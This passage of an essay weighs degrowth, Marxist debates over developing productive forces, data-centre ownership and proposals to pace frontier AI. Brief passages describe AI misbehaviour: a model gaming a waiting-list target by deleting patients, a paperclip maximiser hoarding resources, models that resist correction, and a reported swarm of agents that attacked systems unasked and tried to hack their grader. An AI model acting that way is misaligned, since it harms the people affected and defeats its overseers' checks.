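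World GDP roughly quadruples under the report's plan, although Common Dreams' *Road Maps for a Finite Planet* (2026) presents the report as a guide to degrowth and the American economist Noah Smith attacked it as one. Output has to grow because the world's average income is only €1,410 a month. If output stayed where it is and every country received the same income per person, average income in North America and Oceania would fall by 69%. Milanovic made a similar objection in 2017, arguing that degrowth would lower the incomes of 90% of people in rich countries.

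Parrique calls the plan slow growth, and objects to its finding that "targeted sufficiency" can beat degrowth. The report compares its own plan with a world that converges on €15,000 and changes nothing else, which warms by 1.9°C. He answers that this is a recession, since degrowth always includes a change in what the economy produces. With the same restructuring in every case, the lower targets do better:

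| Income per person in 2100 | French GDP per person, change from 2020 | World emissions (billion tonnes) | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| €60,000 | +54% | 1,075 | 1.8°C |
| €45,000 | +16% | 955 | 1.7°C |
| €30,000 | −22% | 776 | 1.7°C |
| €15,000 | −61% | 553 | 1.5°C |

Parrique is right about the comparison, but the same figures show how much income people would lose for each tenth of a degree avoided. Lowering the target from €60,000 to €15,000 cuts everyone's income in 2100 by three-quarters and avoids 0.3°C of warming, while restructuring alone avoids 0.4°C at the lowest target. A growth advocate could accept every number in the table and still choose the highest income target.

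Chancel and colleagues also value free time at the hourly wage. By this measure, someone who earns €60,000 in 1,000 hours and has 1,000 more hours of leisure than in the high-growth scenarios has the equivalent of €120,000. Adding the value of avoided warming brings the total to about €227,000, roughly twice the total in those scenarios. Parrique repeats the calculation for the €15,000 target, with 250 hours of work a year, and gets about €248,000.

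Valuing leisure at the hourly wage gives every plan the same total for income plus leisure. If an hour of work yields €60 and there are 2,000 hours to divide between work and leisure, the total is 60h + 60(2,000 − h), where h is the number of hours worked. This always equals €120,000, even for someone with no work and no income. An hour's wage is a reasonable price for one extra hour off, but not for time off that leaves someone without the income to buy food. The slower plans therefore come out ahead only because of the value placed on a cooler planet, which the calculation scales up linearly from a single estimate.

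### The UN Roadmap

*The Roadmap for Eradicating Poverty Beyond Growth* (De Schutter, 2026) lists ways for states to end poverty without waiting for GDP to rise. Olivier De Schutter was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, an independent expert who advises governments, until April 2026. According to the University of Reading, whose researchers drafted part of the Roadmap, it contains 80 policy measures and went before the UN Human Rights Council on 25 June 2026. Over 400 people and organisations contributed, and Lean (2026), in *The poverty of growth*, reports that they include trade unions and governments.

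De Schutter says that relying on growth as the only way out of poverty is "neither realistic nor sustainable", as quoted in *UN-backed roadmap provides blueprint for eradicating poverty beyond growth*. The roadmap's measures include an "extreme wealth line", a counterpart to the poverty line. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who wrote that part, wants the line to show where private fortunes begin to endanger democracy and the environment.

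The Roadmap's case is good for countries that are rich enough to end poverty and have not done so, but weaker for the poorest countries. The Global Justice Project puts Sudan's GDP per person at about €51 a month, which is too little to pay for decent hospitals however it is shared out. Sudan needs growth or large transfers from abroad, and the Project's plan includes both, with Sudan's income rising 98-fold by 2100.

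### From the economy's aims to the machine's

Neither report is mainly about AI, though Ecohustler's *Equality within planetary limits* quotes Piketty contrasting his plan with the "technology-driven visions of tech-autocrats". O'Neill and colleagues link the economy to AI directly through "alignment", AI researchers' term for the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, without harmful side effects. They argue that an economy that pursues growth is similarly misaligned with human wellbeing, and that AI developed inside it will be too. At worst, they argue, a very capable system would pursue endless growth and treat people as raw material.

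They also fear that AI could widen inequality and that explosive growth would outweigh any gain in resource efficiency. They compared estimates of how exposed 417 occupations are to automation with workers' ratings of how satisfying and meaningful their jobs are. The most exposed jobs were the less satisfying ones according to estimates from 2013, but that pattern weakens or reverses with estimates from 2023, because language models can do some of the work of teachers and therapists. Part of the shift may be due to the different methods used by the two research teams that made the estimates, and exposure to automation doesn't necessarily mean a job will be lost.

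The argument is weakest where it moves from the economy's goal to the machine's. An economy does not have a goal in the way a person does. Growth results from what companies, households and governments do, and most of them have narrower aims. Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer and solutions that pass a test, rather than training it to raise GDP. O'Neill and colleagues offer only an analogy, since they describe no stage of training at which the aim of endless growth would enter and name no system that has acquired it.

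A more modest claim is that growth pushes companies to develop AI in harmful ways. Companies do face such pressure, but it comes from competition and profit. A company that depends on advertising has a reason to train its video feed to hold attention, and companies in a race have a reason to test less and release sooner. Otchere (2026), in *Growth mania is fueling dangerous advances in AI*, likewise blames growth for letting a few technology leaders gamble with everyone's future. But two states in an arms race would face the same pressure even if neither economy grew, and a government can change the incentives with liability rules or compulsory testing while its economy grows.

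O'Neill and colleagues could reply that such rules address one incentive at a time, while a post-growth economy would weaken the profit motive everywhere. That might well slow the race between companies, but it would not solve the technical problem. A cooperative that trained a model to shorten hospital waiting lists could still end up with one that quietly removed untreated patients from the list.

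### Enough, instead of as much as possible

Their main technical proposal is satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once instead of maximising a single measure. A satisficer accepts any plan that gives people enough of things like health and education while keeping emissions, water use and other pressures below their ceilings. A surplus in one area cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

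The thresholds would come from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum that people need, its outer ring marks the limits of the Earth's natural systems, and a good economy stays between them. O'Neill and colleagues sketch a hypothetical future in which AI improves health, education and access to energy but worsens employment, equality, water use and the climate. The sketch shows why a single GDP figure would mislead, but it includes no method for deciding what to do when progress on one threshold sets back another. Most decisions about data centres involve such trade-offs.

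Satisficing, or giving an AI a limited target, is also less safe than it sounds. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who imagined an AI that turns the world into paperclips, pointed out that a system told to make a million paperclips can never be certain it has finished, so it may keep using resources to check its count. Limits on the resources it may use would help, provided it could not get around them.

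O'Neill and colleagues would govern AI as a commons, a resource that its users manage together. They suggest turning the leading laboratories into not-for-profit bodies, or creating an international institute modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Schwope and Schröder (2025), in *Beyond AI Futurism*, make a less drastic proposal for Europe, with publicly owned compute, open models and a proportionality rule that a system's public value must justify its ecological harm. Utz (2026), in *Environmental Slow AI*, wants designers to build restraint into products, for example by making resource use visible and adding friction where today's systems remove it.

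### Convivial tools and decomputing

In *Tools for Conviviality*, the social critic Ivan Illich divided tools by how they affect their users. A convivial tool, such as a bicycle, extends what its owner can do and stays under the owner's control. An industrial tool makes people dependent and may crowd out alternatives until nobody can manage without it, as cars have in many cities. O'Neill and colleagues apply the distinction to AI. They argue that a system people use for a particular problem can be convivial, but an agent that makes decisions for them cannot. They point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

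This is in tension with the rest of the programme. Shorter working hours depend on machines taking over work, and agents are the kind of AI best suited to that. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that very advanced AI might one day help societies distribute goods by need instead of by price. That would take a lot of compute, and people would depend on the AI as heavily as they have on anything.

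Others want less AI altogether. In *The case for AI degrowth* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), Schmelzer and Lange extend the degrowth programme to AI itself. Dan McQuillan, a British critic of AI, uses "decomputing" to mean refusing both giant data centres and the habit of handing social problems to computers. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) proposes a Limits to AI Act for the United States. O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, would tax compute or cap its energy use but hope to direct what remains towards human needs.

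One argument for limiting compute now is that data centres last a long time once built. SCNAT's *Artificial intelligence can boost economic growth in an unprecedented way*, based on research by Marion Meyers, warns that today's investment may lock societies into infrastructure that harms the environment and depends on growth. A data centre with its own gas turbines, for example, has to run for years to repay its cost. Another argument is that much compute goes into advertising and video feeds, which degrowth advocates would rank well below hospitals.

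Compute is still a small target for cuts. The IEA projects that all data centres together will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, while the Global Justice Project estimates that cattle farming alone causes 11% of global emissions. Advocates of limits can answer that AI's electricity use is growing fast, and that blocking a new data centre is easier than changing what billions of people eat. Those points support acting early, but they don't show that the compute is worth less than the power it uses.

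### Evidence, jobs and public debt

Ivan Savin and Jeroen van den Bergh, two environmental economists, reviewed 561 studies of degrowth in 2024 and classed almost 90% as opinion rather than analysis. Few of the studies used data, and even fewer used a formal model. Many of those with data relied on small or unrepresentative samples.

The field has changed since many of those studies appeared. *A broader landscape of post-growth pathways* finds that most post-growth scenarios date from the past five years. Some of the reviewed work was also conceptual, and what counts as enough cannot be determined from data alone. But a proposal to shrink whole economies needs better evidence than a proposal to change a tax rate, and anyone should be less confident in degrowth after a review that finds so little good evidence.

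Parrique describes three models that test whether jobs and public finances would collapse under degrowth, as critics claim. In a simulation of Sweden by Zwetsloot and colleagues, seven policies shrink GDP by about 35% between 2026 and 2050, while poverty, inequality and unemployment all fall. Briens modelled France from 2010 to 2060 and found that GDP fell by half, unemployment was below 2.5% after 2030 and public debt remained stable at under 60% of GDP. In a model of six countries by Mihci and Attar, emissions fall by 56% and GDP by 27% over a decade, with almost no change in employment.

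These results show that the policies can work together in theory, but only if many conditions are met. If output per hour in Sweden rose by 0.85% a year while GDP fell by 35%, the economy would need about 47% fewer hours of work. The simulation avoids mass unemployment because it cuts working time by 55%. Mihci and Attar cut hours by a quarter with no loss of pay. If wages began at 60% of GDP and the total wage bill held steady, wages would end at about 82% of GDP, leaving much less for profits, rents and replacing worn-out machines.

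Debt and pensions raise the same difficulty. If the economy shrank by 35%, a government that owed 100% of GDP would owe 154%, even if it never borrowed again. Pension promises would also be harder to keep. Growth has also made conflict easier to manage, because it lets some people gain without others losing. Otchere (2026), in *It's the end of growth as we know it*, thinks this may matter as much as growth's effect on living standards.

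The usual reply is that wealth taxes could meet the promises, and that public services would reduce the need for large private pensions. The taxes could meet them for a time, but a steep wealth tax shrinks the wealth it taxes. The Global Justice Project would therefore put the early revenue into a fund whose investment income later replaces the taxes. Such a fund works best when the world economy is growing, as it does in the project's scenario.

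### Political support and innovation

Degrowth advocates largely concede that politics is their greatest obstacle. Slameršak and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for a post-growth scenario of ambitious mitigation and high human well-being*, conclude that post-growth would face fewer physical and technical limits than growth-based climate plans, but stronger political and cultural opposition. Savin and van den Bergh found that the most solid of the few studies on public support found degrowth politically infeasible. Even the milder Global Justice plan would leave 14% of people in North America and Oceania with lower money incomes than today. Its planners expect fierce resistance, but argue that voters eventually won shorter working hours, which also took long campaigns and new laws.

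Growth advocates also object that a shrinking economy would invent less. Companies invest in research because they expect to sell more, and poor countries use the resulting vaccines and solar panels. Schwope and Schröder answer, following the economist Mariana Mazzucato, that public money helped fund many past breakthroughs and that governments could direct more of it to social needs. A country that cut advertising and weapons could spend more on medical research. But tax revenue normally falls with GDP, so research would need a growing share of a shrinking budget that also has to cover pensions, debt payments and the universal services on which the rest of the programme depends.

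## The Marxist dispute over developing the productive forces

Socialists disagree about degrowth. Most earlier Marxists expected socialism to produce more than capitalism, and accused private owners of holding production back. Other socialists now think that much of what capitalism has built is unfit for a socialist society to inherit. The first group would want to take over a data centre, while many in the second would want to switch it off.

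### Marx's claim

Marx summarised his theory of history in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859). He argued that people who produce things together enter into relations of production, the arrangements that determine who controls tools, land and labour. At first these relations help the productive forces to develop. Later they turn into "fetters", and "an era of social revolution" begins. A craft guild, for example, trains apprentices and spreads skill, but its limits on how many workers a master may employ get in the way once someone wants to open a factory.

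Marx wrote that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he saw much good in capitalism because communism would not be possible without it. A socialist who reads him this way might wait until Microsoft and Google have built their data centres before fighting over who owns them.

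Marx's preface is a weak basis for a policy. Sayer (1987) points out in *The Violence of Abstraction* that Marx never defines productive forces in the preface, so later writers had to supply a definition.

### Cohen's version

In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen counted workers' skill and technical knowledge as productive forces, along with tools and materials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022), he measured their growth by how little labour it takes to meet the producers' basic physical needs. By this demanding standard, an AI system develops the productive forces if it cuts the hours needed to grow food or build a house, but not if it only improves a video feed, even if the feed earns a lot of money.

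Cohen's first thesis is that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history. In a later restatement, he treats the rest of the theory as depending on this claim. His argument starts from three facts about people. They are somewhat rational, so when they see a way to get something they want, they usually take it. They live in scarcity and have to work more than they would like. They are intelligent enough to find ways to improve their situation. Such people will occasionally discover methods that save labour, and will seldom give them up.

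Cohen's second thesis is that the level of the productive forces explains the relations of production. This looks odd because the relations also affect the forces, since capitalism plainly speeds up invention. Cohen replied that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, so a trait's effect can explain why the trait is there. In the same way, he thought, capitalism lasts as long as it suits the further development of the productive forces, and gives way when it no longer does.

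Jon Elster, another founder of analytical Marxism, objected that biologists can point to natural selection, whereas Cohen had no mechanism that would select the right relations of production. Cohen answered that the explanation of hollow bones was already good before anyone understood genetics. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2008), in *Critiques & Reconstructions of Classical Historical Materialism*, offers a partial mechanism: when things go badly, rulers try changes, and those that work tend to last. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that the best arrangement will win, or that anyone will be strong enough to remove a ruling class that benefits from stagnation.

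The first thesis has problems too. As the philosopher Joshua Cohen pointed out, rational people who want to be richer can conquer their neighbours or squeeze their workers harder instead of developing the productive forces. Critics cite the long stagnation of imperial China and the return of serfdom in Poland as counterexamples. Wright therefore defends a weaker claim, that productive forces are more likely to advance than to go backwards. If the chance of an important advance in any century is only 10%, and people rarely lose what they have gained, the chance of no advance in 4,000 years is about 1.5% (0.9^40).

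The weaker claim is much easier to believe, but it gives much less support to anyone who wants to build quickly. A tendency that works over thousands of years does not show whether this decade's spending on chips is an advance, or whether waiting five years would matter. Left Voice, a Trotskyist publication, attacks the stronger version as fatalism and likens Cohen to the socialist leaders before the First World War who trusted industrial progress to bring about socialism.

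Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022) recounts that Cohen thought the end of the Soviet Union confirmed the theory that the possible forms of society depend on the level of the productive forces. In his view, Russia had tried to build socialism on too poor a base. If he is right, socialists need more technology before they can succeed. But the case would be more convincing if Marxists could say in advance what level is high enough.

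### Building fast and using badly

Capitalism's record fits poorly with the expectation that it will hold technology back. Sales of AI computing capacity, for example, have recently grown about 2.5-fold a year.

In *History, Labour and Freedom* (1988), Cohen considered a milder test, on which capitalism fetters the productive forces if another system would develop them faster. He doubted that such fettering would lead to revolution either, since people rarely overthrow a system that is still delivering improvements. He concluded that the most important fettering is in how the productive forces are used, because capitalism is very good at creating advanced technology but bad at using it well. His example was computing, which he argued brings unemployment and duller jobs under capitalism but could give people more leisure and education in a different society.

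This distinction fits AI closely. A company can double its compute in a year and use most of it to target advertisements, while a hospital that would benefit more cannot afford it. Someone who cares about use will want the data centres used for different purposes, but can still accept that the company built them quickly.

Speed still matters, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose private owners expand compute 2.5-fold a year and put 30% of it to good use, while a public owner starts with the same amount, expands it twofold a year and puts 60% to good use. The public owner does twice as much good at the start, but the private owners overtake it after a little over three years, even though they waste 70% of their compute. If both slowed to the same growth rate before then, the public owner would stay ahead permanently. The socialist case for a takeover is therefore stronger the sooner one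 expects the present growth to end.

Judging whether productive forces are used well also requires a standard. G. A. Cohen suggested something like the standard of living. Joshua Cohen replies in *Minimalist Historical Materialism* that this doesn't settle whether more work for more pay is an improvement, or whether a society should aim for the highest total, average or minimum. An AI system that makes most people richer but leaves some clerks unemployed would raise the total and the average but may lower the minimum.

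Wright worries that the gap between what machines could do for people and what they actually do, though a good reason to want political change, does not make that change likely. Marx thought his theory predicted a revolution, and Cohen's revision gives up most of that prediction.

### More output or less toil

Cohen made another criticism of capitalism that degrowth advocates can accept almost entirely. When a firm becomes more productive, it can make the same amount with less work or make more with the same work. Cohen argued that competition pushes firms towards more output, because a firm that chose shorter hours would lose sales and fall behind its rivals. For example, a software company whose AI agents double what each programmer produces could halve everyone's hours. But if its competitors keep full hours and halve their prices, it will soon go out of business.

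Working hours have fallen despite the output bias. *G.A. Cohen on the output bias* (Bertram, 2024) cites research by Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park, who found that hours have dropped since 1870 by about half in continental Europe and a third in English-speaking countries. Germans worked 231 more hours a year than Americans in 1960, but 365 fewer in 1998. Both countries were capitalist throughout. Unions and laws can evidently overcome much of the bias, partly because a limit on hours that applies to every firm puts none at a disadvantage.

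Bertram sees two further difficulties. First, the pressure comes more from markets than from private ownership, so worker-owned firms would feel it too, and by the end of his life Cohen himself thought that a complex economy needed markets. Second, states compete with one another, and a government that fears a rival will prefer output to leisure, as Soviet planners did. This matters greatly for AI, because American and Chinese leaders both describe it as a contest between nations, and a change of owner would not end that contest.

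Some American socialists want to turn AI's gains into free time. In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders published a report on AI and jobs that recommended a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Someone can support a shorter week and also want more AI, because machines would have to make up for the lost hours.

### The left that wants to build

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek gave this outlook its modern form in their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013). They complained that capitalism no longer delivered the future people had been promised, and that ingenuity went into patent disputes and slightly better gadgets. They wanted the left to repurpose capitalism's infrastructure instead of smashing it, and admired Cybersyn, the computer network that Salvador Allende's government built to coordinate Chilean industry in the early 1970s. Despite the similar name, left accelerationism has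 little in common with Silicon Valley's effective accelerationism, because Williams and Srnicek blamed markets for slowing useful technology down.

The British writer Aaron Bastani went further in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He expected solar power, automation, gene editing, cultured meat and asteroid mining to make energy, labour, health, food and materials extremely cheap. Companies would then need patents and monopolies to keep prices up, and a socialist government could remove them. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen very fast, which gives his argument some support. But frontier compute fits it poorly because it needs scarce chips and a great deal of power.

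Leigh Phillips, a science journalist, argues more concretely that the useful and the profitable overlap but are not the same. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), he and Michal Rozworski give the example of antibiotics. Patients take them for only a week or two and doctors hold the newest ones in reserve, so drug companies have largely stopped looking for more. In this case, capitalism blocks development as well as use. A comparable gap in AI would be the lack of a model for a disease whose sufferers cannot pay. Phillips and Rozworski also argue that computers could help plan an economy, citing the enormous operations that Walmart and Amazon plan internally. But both companies can see the prices of everything they buy and sell, and a fully planned economy would have to manage without those prices.

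Phillips and the geographer Matt Huber turned this outlook against degrowth in Jacobin's *Kohei Saito's "Start From Scratch" Degrowth Communism* (2024). They write that workers in rich countries have had four decades of weak wages and shrinking public services, and that about 60% of Americans live paycheck to paycheck. They consider it both wrong and politically disastrous to tell such people that they consume too much. The 60% figure does not quite answer the charge, because people who live paycheck to paycheck have no savings but may still consume a lot. Phillips and Huber's political point is stronger, since a socialist party needs the votes of people who want a higher standard of living.

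### Saito's reply

Their target, Kohei Saito, is a philosopher at the University of Tokyo. His *Slow Down* has sold more than half a million copies in Japan, according to the biography published with one of his 2025 articles. According to Royle's summary in *Marx Against Techno-Optimism* (2024), Saito argues that late in life Marx read widely in soil science and the history of communal societies, lost his earlier interest in developing the productive forces, and became what Saito calls a degrowth communist.

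Many Marxists dispute this. *Two (wrong) views on Marx, degrowth, and productivism*, published in Links, calls it anachronistic, because in 1868 industry still existed in only a small part of the world and nobody had reason to plan for shrinking it. The article also faults Huber and Phillips for accepting the idea of an earlier Marx who simply wanted to master nature. Whether a data centre is worth having does not depend on who is right about Marx's notebooks.

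In a separate argument about technology, Saito says that capitalists choose to develop machines that help them control workers and extract resources cheaply. A socialist government that inherited these machines would inherit that control too. Saito therefore wants socialists to start from scratch in many cases. Huber and Phillips attack that phrase, and a writer for Resilience defends it.

The historian David Noble described an example in *Forces of Production* (1984). After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. The other, numerical control, ran on instructions that programmers wrote in an office. Industry adopted numerical control, and Noble argued that managers preferred it because it took decisions away from the shop floor. The US Air Force, which paid for much of the work, also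 wanted complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could easily make by hand. Control was therefore probably one of several motives, so the case shows that owners can shape a technology but not that they always do.

Saito also denies being a technophobe. In The Ideas Letter's *How Marx Can Save the Planet*, he calls for massive investment in renewable energy and electric vehicles, and warns only against relying on "dream technologies" such as nuclear fusion. His programme resembles the degrowth programme but adds common ownership of essentials such as housing and transport. He still insists that natural limits constrain any society, capitalist or communist.

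That last claim is separate from the one about control. A new owner can redesign a machine that was built to discipline workers, but if the problem is the total amount of energy and material used, the redesign helps only if it reduces that amount. Huber and Phillips fairly reply to this second claim that limits change when technology improves, but they need to show that a particular limit will change in time.

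### What another owner would inherit

An AI data centre is a good test case for Saito's argument about control because some of its parts are tied much more closely to the owner's aims than others.

| Part | Use to a new owner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, grid connection, cooling | Almost unchanged | They supply power and remove heat whatever the chips compute |
| AI chips and the links between them | Unchanged for a few years | They do the same arithmetic for a hospital as for an advertiser |
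| General language models | Good after some retraining | The company chose what the model refuses, favours and recommends |
| Models that rank posts and advertisements | Poor without a new training goal | Developers trained them to predict clicks and hold attention |
| Software that monitors workers | Little or none | Control is its purpose |

The expensive parts are near the top of the table, so Huber and Phillips have the stronger argument on hardware. Saito's point applies mainly to software, which costs less to replace. This weakens the case for demolishing a data centre on the grounds that capitalists built it.

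But two features of the hardware support Saito's position. Companies build very large sites partly because they train very large models, and an owner who wanted many modest models for schools and clinics might have chosen smaller sites in other places. Chips also go out of date, so a government that took over a data centre would soon have to buy replacements from the same few suppliers. It would need engineers too, who could earn more elsewhere, and it could not nationalise their knowledge, which is a productive force by Cohen's definition.

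Large sites also concentrate power in whoever runs them. A state that owned most of the compute could monitor its citizens more easily than a company could, and could do more with the information. Compute operators can learn what their customers are asking about and electricity grid operators cannot, so people's comfort with centralised public grids may not extend to centralised compute.

### China's "new quality productive forces"

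China's government has made developing the "productive forces", Marx's term, an official goal. During the Cultural Revolution, however, Mao's supporters denounced what they called the theory of productive forces, the idea that socialism had to wait for economic development. Deng Xiaoping brought the idea back after 1978 to justify markets and foreign investment.

Xi Jinping introduced the phrase "new quality productive forces" on a visit to north-east China in September 2023. In January 2024 he told the Politburo that it meant growth led by innovation rather than by ever more labour, capital and materials. He said its main sign was a large rise in total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. He also said that the relations of production had to change to suit the new forces, as Marx's 1859 preface argues. He proposed reforms to markets, research funding and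 education, but did not propose that workers take over their companies.

AI is central to the plans that followed. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" campaign to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The guidelines set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan that repeat both the doctrine and the campaign. An older programme, "East Data, West Computing", directs new data centres to western provinces, where land and renewable power are plentiful.

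An adoption target measures how widely people use AI, so it comes closer to Cohen's concern than a count of chips does. But widespread use can still be bad, since an office can meet the target with AI software that tracks its staff.

China also provides a rough test of Cohen's claim about toil. China's National Bureau of Statistics reports that employees of Chinese enterprises worked about 49 hours a week on average in 2024, well above the usual figure in Europe. Much of the Chinese economy is private, so this can't settle the case for or against socialism. But it does support Bertram's suspicion that a state, even if its leaders invoke Marx, will favour output when it competes with other states.

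### Left-wing arguments over data centres since 2025

Sanders called for a pause on new American data centres in December 2025. He wanted to give democratic politics time to catch up and to ensure that the benefits went to everyone, not only the richest 1%. This is an objection to the relations of production, so it would not apply to a data centre whose gains were shared. A degrowth advocate who thinks AI uses too much power would want the pause to continue even after Sanders's reforms were enacted.

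Timothy Mitchell makes a more radical objection in *The Alibi of Capital* (2026), which Kristóf Szombati examines in the Review of Democracy's *The Opposite of Growth Is Not Degrowth* (2026). Mitchell argues that capital is a claim on money that other people will pay later, and that talk of growth and technology hides this. When Uber went public in 2019, valued at $82 billion, it owned no cars and had never made a profit. Investors were buying a share of roughly a fifth of every future fare. Lenders who finance a data centre are likewise buying a share of what its users will pay.

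Mitchell's history of the Aswan High Dam suggests how such claims can affect what gets built. The World Bank added irrigation canals to the plan so that Egyptian farmers could switch from food crops to cotton and sugar cane, which would earn the money to repay bondholders. A company that has borrowed heavily to buy chips similarly has a reason to prefer the uses of AI that bring in money soonest.

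Szombati, who writes as a Marxist, doubts that Mitchell can explain what makes capitalist production productive. The doubt applies with some force to data centres, which are computing machines as well as claims on future income. A theory that covers only the claims provides no way to distinguish a useful data centre from a useless one.

Socialists who want the machines without private owners' claims on them usually propose public ownership. California took a small step in that direction in September 2025, when it passed a law setting up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and other work in the public interest. The state would build its own capacity, which avoids a fight over anyone's property. But it would still have to buy chips on the same market as Google and Microsoft, and under the law the project depends on the legislature funding it.

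## The case for slowing AI while keeping growth

Public ownership would change who controls a data centre, but the models inside it could keep improving just as fast. Some people who favour growth see that speed as the main problem. They want to slow AI because they think it carries dangers that other technologies do not.

Developers train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so nobody can be sure how it will act in untested situations. Bad behaviour in a weak model is mostly a nuisance, but a model better than people at planning and computer security could do enormous damage and might keep people from correcting it. AI has also begun to speed up AI research, so models could become dangerous faster than anyone learns to control them.

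### Pausing and pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went much further. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes their plan as a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to dislike technology in general, however. They seem to want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to arrive eventually, and they suggest genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to guide the world through it.

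Many people inside the industry want something milder. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they do not ask for the slowdown itself. They argue that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world does not yet have a way to slow down together.

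Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, signed the letter and in September called for an actual slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI progress has sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident did little damage, but he fears a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

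Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes developers can build AI safely, that its benefits are large and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He instead outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

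The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a new model to build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that waits can still use its previous model, so if the new one makes research 20% faster, the company loses a little over two days of progress in a 14-day wait and 15 days in a 90-day wait. The extra time for testing may matter more than this delay.

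Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants to set the speed of a race his own company is winning, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei can answer that he is asking for a law, which would bind Anthropic too. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on state laws and liability but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low and that the company speeds up the race by taking part. Amodei concedes that a company in the lead accelerates the field.

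Companies could keep using their data centres to run existing models while the development of better ones slowed. But investors have paid for much of the buildout in the hope of far better models, so a credible long slowdown would probably shrink the buildout even without any limit on construction.

### Protection first

In the early 2000s, Bostrom proposed letting technology advance but changing the order in which it arrives, by speeding up technologies that protect people and holding back those that endanger them. He called this differential technological development. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularised a version of it in 2023 as "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for "defensive", among other things. Typical protective technologies include quickly adaptable vaccines, air filters for public buildings and software with fewer flaws, all of which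 add to growth because they are products.

Many technologies both protect and endanger people. Dawn Song, a Meta research executive who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, reports that AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Both attackers and the engineers who repair these flaws want that ability. Even a short delay before general release can help by giving the engineers a head start.

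Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on society's ability to adapt. They regard AI as transformative, but expect the pace of that transformation to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve. They want serious reform of institutions, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience includes a hospital's ability to keep treating patients when its computers fail. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, gives their example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. In response, they ask whether the trials themselves could work differently.

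If Kapoor and colleagues are right, slowing AI would harm patients less than opponents of a slowdown fear, because clinical trials would have delayed many of the cures anyway. Reforming the trials might also help those patients more than building another data centre. But slow institutions delay AI's benefits more than its harms, because a new drug needs a regulator's approval and a cyberattack does not. Resilience is a good answer to attacks that people can recover from. Those who fear extinction reply that there would be no recovery, so they also want to hold back the most dangerous systems.

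### Growth against a chance of extinction

The economist Charles Jones worked out how much of that danger a society should accept for the sake of growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) models an AI that raises consumption per person by 10% for each year of use, but each year also brings some chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run the AI, and survivors keep the higher consumption permanently.

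To compare the two sides, he needs a value for human life. Economists infer one from what people demand for accepting small risks, such as extra pay for a dangerous job. A typical American figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. Call that ratio v. If g is the growth from another year of AI and p is the chance of extinction, the extra year is worth it as long as

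p × v ≤ g.

With g at 10% and p at 1%, society should keep developing AI until v reaches 10. The value of v starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from each extra dollar. How fast it rises depends on how curved the utility function is.

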